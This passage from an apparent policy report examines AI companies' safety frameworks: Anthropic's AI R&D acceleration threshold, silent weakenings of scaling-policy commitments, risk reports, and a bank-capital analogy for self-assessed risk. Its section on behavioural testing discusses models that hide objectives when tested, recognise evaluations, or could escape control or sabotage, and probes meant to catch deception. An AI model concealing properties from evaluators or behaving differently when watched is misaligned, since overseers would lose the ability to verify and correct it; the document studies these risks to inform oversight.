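The baseline for "otherwise" has changed too. Anthropic now compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The fastest stretch of a period can't be slower than the period's average, so this second comparison is probably at least as demanding as the old one with 2018 to 2024. For example, if progress averaged 10 points a year on some scale but reached 15 in the best years, a doubling would require 20 points a year measured against the average and 30 measured against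 the best years. A company can therefore change a threshold substantially by changing the baseline, even if it still describes the threshold as a doubling.

Anthropic came close to the threshold that summer. The public version of its August risk report put the acceleration of AI progress at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the acceleration might plausibly have exceeded two overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish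 1.97 from 2, so the company's description of the acceleration as below two was more a judgement than a measurement.

Anthropic made the declaration in its S-1, the filing for its sale of shares to the public. In the first version, dated 26 October 2026, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the assessment was of a single model and the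 announcement was about the direction of the company's research.

It makes sense to let expectations count because test scores reflect research that is already months old, so a company that waited for them would always react late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and forecasts for future models were among the material it redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Experts can also disagree about when a threshold was crossed. Four days before the announcement, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had probably already crossed it. She works at METR but based her conclusion on the public version of the assessment and had not seen the private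 evidence.

This episode also partly tests the incentive not to declare that a threshold has been crossed. Nine months before the announcement, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. Meeting the threshold now leads to a programme of work: recording critical development activity and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour, researching better security, testing models for misaligned goals, and reporting on progress. Karnofsky had predicted that honest reporting would be easier once the consequences were less drastic, and Anthropic did then declare a crossing that it could have kept disputing.

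One case can't establish the cause, though. The company's progress had also accelerated in the meantime, and a company that sells shares has another reason to be candid, because investors can sue over misleading statements. If Karnofsky is right, a regulator also faces an uncomfortable tradeoff, since the company is more willing to report a danger because it has promised to do less in response.

### What behavioural tests can establish

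Most of the tests described so far are behavioural: people give the model a task and observe what it does. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that regulators are starting to rely on such tests for conclusions the tests cannot support, namely that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control, or has only limited catastrophic abilities. Its central argument is that a model that conceals a property whenever it is tested produces the same record as a model that never had the property, so a regulator cannot tell from a clean record which of the two was tested.

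One group of researchers uses the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a rule relies on and the access independent testers can get. They compared the two for 21 laws and other governance instruments, using a five-step scale that runs from observing a model's outputs to examining its internal workings and beyond. California's S.B. 53 was among the worst, because supporting its claims about catastrophic risk requires a kind of access that independent testers do not normally have. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models did somewhat better, since special access arrangements could close the gap.

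The logic holds for a model that hides perfectly, but a regulator is more likely to face one that hides imperfectly. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that tests would expose it half the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. If the tests would expose it only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent. So behavioural tests can provide some evidence that a property is absent, but how much depends on how often they would catch a model that has it, and nobody knows that for hidden objectives.

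The argument also applies more strongly to some thresholds in safety frameworks than to others. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that an ability is present. In biology, the difficulty has mostly been that models do well on the tests but the company does not know what their success would mean in a real laboratory. Even a complete understanding of the model's internal workings would not answer that. For AI-accelerated research, Anthropic measures the pace of progress over many models, so concealment by one of them matters less. The argument is strongest for sabotage thresholds, where the worry is that a model might behave well because it has recognised a test. Experiments have already found models distinguishing tests from real use.

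Seth and Sankarapu also want outside testers to look inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical tool trained to recognise a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as one that accompanies deceptive answers. In one set of experiments they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If a method caught hidden objectives that reliably, a clean result in the example above would lower the chance from 10 per cent to about half a per cent. But the experiments covered deceptive answers in prepared scenarios, and a probe that works there may miss a different kind of concealment in a new model.

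A company could also train a model so that the probe's readings look right. Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to their proposal to be that it might replace one kind of weak assurance with another. They therefore ask for three independent lines of internal evidence, minimum standards set in advance by someone other than the company, and publication of the result whether or not the claim holds up. They concede that parts of this are not yet practical for the largest models. Their estimates of what testers can see reflect the access common in 2024 and 2025, and METR has since worked with far more private material at Anthropic. For now, a regulator can ask companies to state which of their claims rest on something a model did and which rest on something it failed to do, and give less weight to the second kind.

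### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks were measuring risks that determined their own obligations before AI companies were. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a large bank could calculate how much capital it needed from its own estimate of each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower would fail to repay within a year. A lower estimate reduced the capital the bank needed, so it could lend more.

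To prevent abuse, the rules required supervisors to approve each of a bank's risk models. The bank also had to have used the model internally for at least three years, and it had to check the model against actual defaults every year. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used the German central bank's register of large loans for 2008 to 2012 to test whether the estimates were accurate under these safeguards. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 had adopted the new approach, and these accounted for about half of the loans.

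The supervisors could not approve every model at once, so banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. This made it possible to compare two banks that lent to the same firm in the same year, when one had moved its loan to the new system and the other had not. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default, but only the first could hold less capital by estimating low.

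For the same firm in the same year, estimates that affected required capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than estimates that did not. For a typical borrower, the lower estimates reduced required capital by roughly an eighth to a sixth. Yet the loans under the new system defaulted slightly more often, and the banks charged higher interest on them, 8.8 per cent on average against 7.9 per cent. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks knew about the risk and priced it but did not report it.

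They also sorted the loans under the new system into four equal groups by reported risk. The table compares the banks' estimates with what happened.

| Reported probability of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, using the estimate | The same, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
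| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Under the formula, banks gained most from low estimates for borrowers who already looked safe, and those estimates were the furthest off. Honest but imprecise modelling would produce some of this pattern, because the lowest estimates will always include many that are too low by chance. But the highest estimates should then have been too high, and they were too low as well. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates for the same firm than banks with plenty. If the calculation had used actual defaults, the banks together would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 per cent.

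The banks do not seem to have falsified figures to do this, since the estimate for an existing loan did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new system. The bias was worst in loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues suggest that the banks had less reason to include unfavourable information that a computer model does not capture, such as a loan officer's doubts about a firm's managers. The approved models were better than the others at distinguishing risky borrowers from safe ones, but they still underestimated the overall level of risk.

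Much of this applies to AI thresholds. Approving a company's testing method does not ensure an unbiased result, because the company still decides what goes into the test. Bias can build up through many small omissions that no one would call lies. Since the banks' errors were largest where low estimates saved them the most, a regulator should look hardest at the thresholds that would be most expensive for the company to cross.

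A similar bias in AI testing would be harder to detect and could last much longer without anyone proving it. Behn and colleagues could expose the bias because thousands of firms borrowed and some defaulted within months. Nobody can count biological attacks in the same way to find out whether a company underestimated its model, and there are too few frontier companies for a statistical study.

Two of the study's methods could still help. The interest rates banks charged revealed what they really thought of a borrower, and an AI company's commercial conduct may be just as informative. If the company tells investors that its models are transforming its research, or spends heavily to have them do that research, it should not tell a regulator that they contribute little. Regulators can also ask for predictions that can soon be checked, just as the banks' estimates were checked against whether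 borrowers defaulted within a year. Anthropic could state how much faster it expects its next models to improve and by when, confidentially if necessary, and the regulator could compare the forecast with the result.

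## Who can change the promise

A company that can edit its own safety framework has promised only to follow whichever version is in force. Penalties for breaches do not help much, because the company can avoid a breach by changing the text first. The invented company discussed earlier would lose $1 billion by waiting four months. A guaranteed fine of $10 billion would make it wait if the old text still applied, but it could avoid the fine if it were able to adopt a new text the week before the launch. It would then risk only damage to its reputation, and only if outsiders noticed the change and cared about it.

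Few people at Anthropic have to agree to such a change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose it. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board but has no veto over the policy. The 2024 version had the same rule, as quoted in the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

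A framework that nobody could change would soon require the wrong things. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were little more than chat programs. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. The first policy required stronger safeguards once a model showed certain signs that it could copy itself and keep itself running. A year later Anthropic concluded that those abilities, at the levels it had specified, did not justify the safeguards, and decided they should prompt further testing instead.

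When a company loosens a commitment, outsiders can find it hard to tell whether it is learning or backsliding. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That is plausible, but a company that wanted to test less could have given the same explanation.

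Anthropic made a more awkward change on 14 May 2025, when it was about to apply its ASL-3 security standard for the first time. It removed the requirement to protect a model's weights against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with privileged access. It reasoned that the biological threat required many people to have an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee. Anthropic published both this reasoning and a marked-up copy of the standard. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic could change the requirement without anyone outside the company accepting it.

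### What version 3.0 took out

Anthropic had weakened its pause commitment before dropping it. In 2023 the company committed to pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Under the looser 2024 version, if Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at once, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Version 2.2 still committed Anthropic to pause training if a model in training matched or surpassed one that needed ASL-3 security, until that security was in place and the company had established that it was sufficient.

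An escape clause in a footnote qualified all this. The 2023 clause applied only in an extreme emergency, but the second version's was far easier to meet. As Williams and Freund explain, it let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if any other developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the American government to act. Anthropic's changelog for that version describes eleven changes but omits the change to this clause.

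Other companies adopted similar clauses. Since April 2025, OpenAI has been able to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider competitors' models when judging how much risk a release would add.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares the position before and after.

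| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training or releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic promises not to | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals |
| ASL-3 protections | Required at the threshold | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Expected at a later safety level | Recommended to the whole industry |
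| Safeguards for future models | Tiers for two levels beyond current abilities | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Response to rivals | Start high, and go lower if rivals do less | Start lower, and go higher if rivals do more or Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of goals that do not bind the company |

Anthropic also kept some duties that apply regardless of what its rivals do. It will describe its monitoring once its models could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, and it will publish regular risk reports. If it justifies going ahead partly by comparing its models with those of other developers, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation, along with a passage on cyberattacks.

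The only remaining part of the pause commitment is an appendix on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and to keep delaying until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk or until it loses its lead. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own do not yet match theirs. "Highly capable" means that the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so neither promise covers a model that has reached only a biological threshold.

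These promises also don't require Anthropic to delay in the most likely kind of race, in which it is close to several competitors rather than clearly ahead and at least one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic concedes that the commitments are limited and that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether the company would pause even if it could not meet its own unconditional commitments.

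Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. None of the revisions restored the commitment to pause. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause whenever it thinks fit, but did not oblige it to. Version 3.2 tightened the policy by letting the trust demand an outside review of a risk report and requiring the trust's approval of the reviewer. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must now disclose where it has redacted a public risk report, but it can limit the full text to as few as 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with ordinary clearance could see it.

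### Honest limits or a broken promise

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for the rewrite, arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. It added that the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that the strictest requirements would be very hard, perhaps impossible, for one company to meet alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and defined the later safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

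The company also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful rivals did not, had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise before having to choose between keeping and breaking it, so regulators never learned which it would have done.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later changed their minds. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and invoke the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third because they had never thought a pause likely and considered honesty about limits better than a promise the company would not keep. They also credited Anthropic with keeping its existing safeguards and promising a serious effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces at similar cost.

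But their objections were substantial. They argued that the old promise made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that a pause would have alarmed governments in a way that a critical risk report will not. They also thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

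The honest version gives regulators a better forecast of what Anthropic will do, but it restrains the company less. An official who took the old text literally might have counted on a pause that would never have come, and can now plan for a company that will probably keep going. But even a doubtful promise was some deterrent to going ahead, and Anthropic no longer faces it.

Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse. In April 2026 Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its response to a model that reaches its high-risk threshold. Meta still requires strong evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the revision strengthened slightly more of its existing commitments than it weakened. Meta's revision came after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, which is consistent with the worry,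 but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had loosened their frameworks before Anthropic did, so companies evidently did not need its example.

Critics say the promise was firm, and on the wording they have the better case. Karnofsky has described the old commitments to pause as "implied", and the escape clause did make them conditional. But Anthropic opened version 2.2 by calling it a public commitment, and wrote "we will pause" in its rule on training. According to Williams and Freund, many readers took the promise as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

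The critics were still angry on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the organisers also cited the decision to drop the pause commitment. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably had different complaints. The statement is evidence that rewriting the promise did some harm to Anthropic's reputation, but the harm came nine months after the change and did not stop the company from listing its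 shares that same month.

Anthropic then slowed down without being obliged to. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend), and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help build the next one. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved and was moving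 more than 100 technical staff to safety work.

Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence against critics who expected it never to slow down. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and if he is right, the delay was a large sacrifice. In Fearon's terms, Anthropic sank a cost, which shows that it takes the risk seriously, but it did not tie its hands. It chose the length of the delay and will itself decide whether its progress by January is good enough. Outsiders also cannot check when training would otherwise have begun.

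Amodei has not promised anything broader and, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He does write that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also asks Congress for a law that would slow every company. This answers another of Williams and Freund's criticisms, that a company that blames its rivals for its weaker promises should campaign for rules that bind them all.

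### Changes that companies do not announce

Anthropic explained in public why it dropped its pause commitment, but companies are less open about most of their changes. Twelve developers have safety frameworks. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute collected every public version he could retrieve, along with whatever the companies had published about their revisions. Only seven had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven and examined 710 commitments one by one.

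Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, for example, but correcting a typo is not. He then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

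Some companies disclosed only part of a change. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. It described this as "adjusting the update cadence", without saying that the reviews would become less frequent. Zhu's strict standard counts such a change as silent because the company's account omits its direction. His lenient standard counts only changes that the account does not mention at all. OpenAI's removal of a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access is silent under both standards, since OpenAI did not mention it in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

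Companies had published an account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes. The companies had failed to disclose 64 per cent of these by the strict standard, which requires a clear announcement, and 30 per cent by the lenient one, which accepts a hint.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient | Share of altered commitments that became weaker |
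|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 (version 3.0) | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

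The last column includes commitments that the company removed or moved to another document. Across all twelve revisions, 75 per cent of the 306 material changes to existing commitments went in this direction. That does not prove that the frameworks became weaker overall, because the percentage excludes the 173 new commitments the companies added. Zhu's method also counts every change equally, though a single dropped promise may matter more or less than ten small additions.

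Anthropic's account of version 3.0 left out 27 changes, although it was more than 14,000 words long. Most of it explained the company's reasons. One of the omitted changes removed a promise to keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to leave less out, although eight revisions are too few to establish this.

Companies were also vaguer about weakenings than about strengthenings, though they mentioned both about equally often. On the strict standard, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings, but on the lenient standard the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. When Google DeepMind removed "e.g. 2x" from its threshold for accelerated AI research, for instance, it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu does not infer an intention to mislead, since the staff who write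 these accounts may be keener to describe what they have added.

The study has a serious weakness in how Zhu classified the changes. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, classified them first, and Zhu then reviewed the doubtful cases. Every later check also used Claude models, and no other person classified the changes independently. Zhu had written the rules and knew what he expected to find. Using Anthropic's models to judge Anthropic's revisions is also awkward, though the results are not favorable to the company.

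Repeated runs agreed closely on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less on whether the company had announced the change. When two other Claude models classified a sample, agreement on that second question fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The disagreements were mostly about whether an announcement was clear or vague. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. A regulator can therefore be fairly confident that companies fail to describe most changes clearly, but the 30 per cent is only a rough figure.

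Zhu's rates also leave out xAI, because it has never published an account of its revisions to compare them with. Between February and August 2025 it made 34 material changes, weakening 17 existing commitments and strengthening 10. One of those it weakened was a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. The next revision, that December, was mostly an improvement. In June 2026 xAI replaced its one numerical limit on dishonest answers with a general statement about acceptable risk. If its 88 material changes were counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71 per cent and the lenient rate to 43 per cent.

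Some companies have changed a framework without changing its version number. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced this way, mostly to correct small errors. But in March 2025 Meta replaced the file of a framework it had published the month before, and the new text no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones. Copies of "version 1.1" downloaded a few weeks apart could therefore differ on which models Meta had promised to assess.

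### Limiting the power to revise

Zhu proposes that companies should have to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. California law and the EU's Code of Practice already require some explanation of a revision, but a company can satisfy both with the kind of general description that left so many changes unclear. The list would take little work, because the company has both texts and knows why it made the changes.

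A redline, which marks every difference between two versions, is a good start. Anthropic has published one for most of its revisions, though not for version 3.0. It described version 3.1 as a set of minor clarifications, but Zhu found five material changes in it, four of which were weakenings. The redline marked all five, while Anthropic's written summaries omitted one and were vague about another. The redline also marked several trivial edits in the same way, so readers had to work out which changes mattered. A regulator would want both a redline and a list of the material changes.

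Old versions also have to stay public, or nobody can check the list. Anthropic withdrew the three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for its legal duties, from the site that hosts it. But its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each goal completed or substantially changed.

A complete list would still not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment, which it did publicly. Meta also stated openly that it had replaced "Do not release". Disclosing a retreat helps only if customers, staff or governments act on it.

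Employees and regulators would have more chance to act if companies had to give notice before weakening a commitment. A rule might let a company strengthen a commitment at once but require 60 days' notice before it weakens one. During that time, employees could object, and a regulator could ask questions or warn that it would respond with binding rules. The wait would also stop a company from relaxing a requirement just as it was about to apply. Under such a rule, Anthropic's narrower security standard of 14 May 2025 would not have taken effect until mid-July, so the company would have had to launch Claude Opus 4 under the old standard or postpone the launch. But a company that sees a threshold coming a year ahead can give notice early. To prevent that, a regulator could hold each model to the framework in force when its training began.

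Requiring outside approval would be stronger, because the outside body could refuse a change. Anthropic has already given its trust a say over outside reviewers and over risk reports that rely on comparisons with competitors, so a veto over weakening its commitments would be a modest extension. But the trust is part of Anthropic's own structure, and a regulator might prefer an approver that the company did not create. However, an official who approves a weaker commitment shares the blame if something goes wrong, so they may block sensible changes, such as replacing a test that no longer measures anything. A milder rule would require the outside body to publish its opinion before the change takes effect but leave the decision to the company.

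Notice and approval rules that apply only to weakenings work only if regulators can tell which changes are weakenings. Zhu's results are encouraging, because his repeated runs agreed closely on the direction of changes. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 54 strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others, and Zhu counted these as weakenings. A regulator could do the same, so that a company could not avoid the rules by pairing a weakening with an improvement. Anthropic's move from testing every three months to every six would then count as a weakening even if it led to better tests, and the company would need approval before making it.

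The main danger of making promises hard to weaken is that companies will promise less to begin with. Anthropic wrote ambitious commitments in 2023 partly because it expected to revise them, and a company that knew it could never weaken its commitments would have written something closer to version 3.0 from the start. Temporary exceptions could reduce this problem. For example, a company might relax a safeguard for six months, after which the old rule would return unless an outside body extended the exception.

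The same approach could make escape clauses harder to abuse. A company now decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, though it has little information and an incentive to conclude that they are. An assessor with access to several companies would be better informed, and could check the claim before the company lowered its own protections.

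## What public disclosure lets outsiders check

People outside an AI company have to judge its promises mostly from what it publishes. A regulator has to believe that the company will notice when a model crosses a threshold, that it will then act as promised, and that a breach would be discovered and hurt the company. The main kinds of published documents differ in which of these beliefs they support.

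| Document | What the company publishes | What an outsider can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Thresholds, tests and planned responses | What would count as a breach | Whether staff follow it |
| Model report, or "system card" | Test results and safeguards for one model, usually at release | Whether the company looked for dangerous abilities | Tests it left out, and models it never releases |
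| Risk report | Its assessment of the overall risk and its reasons for going ahead | What it did after noticing a danger | Redacted evidence, and failures it has not found |
| Incident notice | An account of something that went wrong | Whether a safeguard failed and how fast the company reacted | Failures that nobody noticed or reported |

Public disclosure is much better at exposing breaches that leave a document missing than breaches that involve poor work. Anyone can see that a company released a model without a system card, but nobody can tell from a well-written card that the testers gave up too early.

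AI companies often report incidents to governments rather than to the public. Zhang and colleagues describe a 24-hour reporting deadline in California when people are in imminent danger, and a two-day deadline under the EU's Code of Practice for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Officials may therefore know about failures that customers and investors never hear of.

### How Anthropic's risk reports work

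Risk reports are the newest and most ambitious of these documents. The series began with Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), and full reports followed in February and August 2026. Anthropic now promises one every three to six months. Each describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, so the information in the latest report can be up to seven months old when the next one appears. To fill the gap, Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public.

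The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which matters because a model that is never sold may never get a system card. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one such model, which Anthropic disclosed in its August report. The model appears to be more powerful than the best one Anthropic sells, and the company has no plans to release it.

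Under Anthropic's current policy, a report must include an internal model if Anthropic determines that it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. Under version 3.0 of the policy, extra risk from biological or chemical weapons could also require a report to include an internal model, but the current wording omits this.

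For each threat, Anthropic uses the report to present its evidence about the models, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and to explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also report any safety goals it missed and noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from those it last described. A regulator can use this part to compare the company's stated plans with what it later reported doing.

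Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The company may then redact the public version to meet legal obligations, protect intellectual property, keep dangerous information from the public or preserve privacy, among other reasons. Anthropic set a stricter limit on redacting commercially sensitive text in the pilot report, saying it had removed such text only where the public benefit did not justify revealing it. In the first full report, Anthropic withheld one appendix completely, including its title.

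An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that a report meets this definition. The reviewer then receives an almost complete copy and has 30 days to comment in public, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. A report on a model below that threshold could therefore withhold most of its evidence on biological weapons without a compulsory review, although the trust may ask for one at any time.

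Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold, but based the announcement on expected future models, which made these rules harder to apply. If no existing model has crossed the threshold, the compulsory review does not yet apply. However, another part of the policy lists what Anthropic will do once it reaches the threshold, including risk reports "subject to external review", with no condition about redactions. The next report is due by mid-February 2027, and a regulator could reasonably ask Anthropic before then which reading it intends to follow.

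### What the August report revealed

The August report disclosed a safeguard failure that outsiders could hardly have discovered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the failure, which affected the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters blocked nothing on these platforms until April 2026 because a setting meant only for internal use had switched them off. The same setting had switched off logging, so nobody reviewed the traffic.

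About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors, many with weak screening, had vetted them. When Anthropic found the gap, it used one of its models to search everything these people had written for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

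Anthropic's early switch to stronger protections in May 2025 had been one of the better pieces of evidence for if-then commitments. But those protections had a large gap for eleven months, and a regulator could not have learned of it from anything the company published during that time. The February risk report did not cover the contractor platforms. Anthropic has now raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

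A company has little reason to invent a story like this about itself, so the admission is credible and reflects well on Anthropic's candour. But a company can disclose only what it knows. The February report was wrong even though it may have been entirely sincere. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion, writing that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

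Readers of the report also learned that it left out an important incident. Anthropic had given one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to check the draft for omissions. Its review called the assessment of misalignment risk candid and largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident it could have described in general terms. According to the review, the incident was among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic published this criticism without describing the incident. A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, but this review at least gave regulators a specific omission to ask about.

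In the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to. His new view depended on the company not having silently left out the worst. He also found several of its claims hard to judge from outside, especially those that relied on details of how Anthropic trains its models. Outsiders can check whether such an argument is consistent, but they would need access to the training records to check whether its premises are true.

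One company's disclosure can also lead another to look for the same fault. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic searched its old records after events at OpenAI prompted a review, and only then discovered that its models had repeatedly had unintended internet access during a test. Anthropic has said that it publishes its failures partly so that other developers will check for them. This benefit does not depend on anyone punishing the company that disclosed the fault.

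### Scoring companies by their paperwork

Few companies publish anything as detailed as a risk report, so researchers comparing them have to rely on whatever is public. The largest such comparison covers the commitments that companies made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights, sharing information about risks and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Most had no capability threshold, but outsiders face the same problem in checking whether companies kept them.

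Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. They then checked each of the 16 companies against every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024 and ignoring leaks and press reports. A company scored one on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise.

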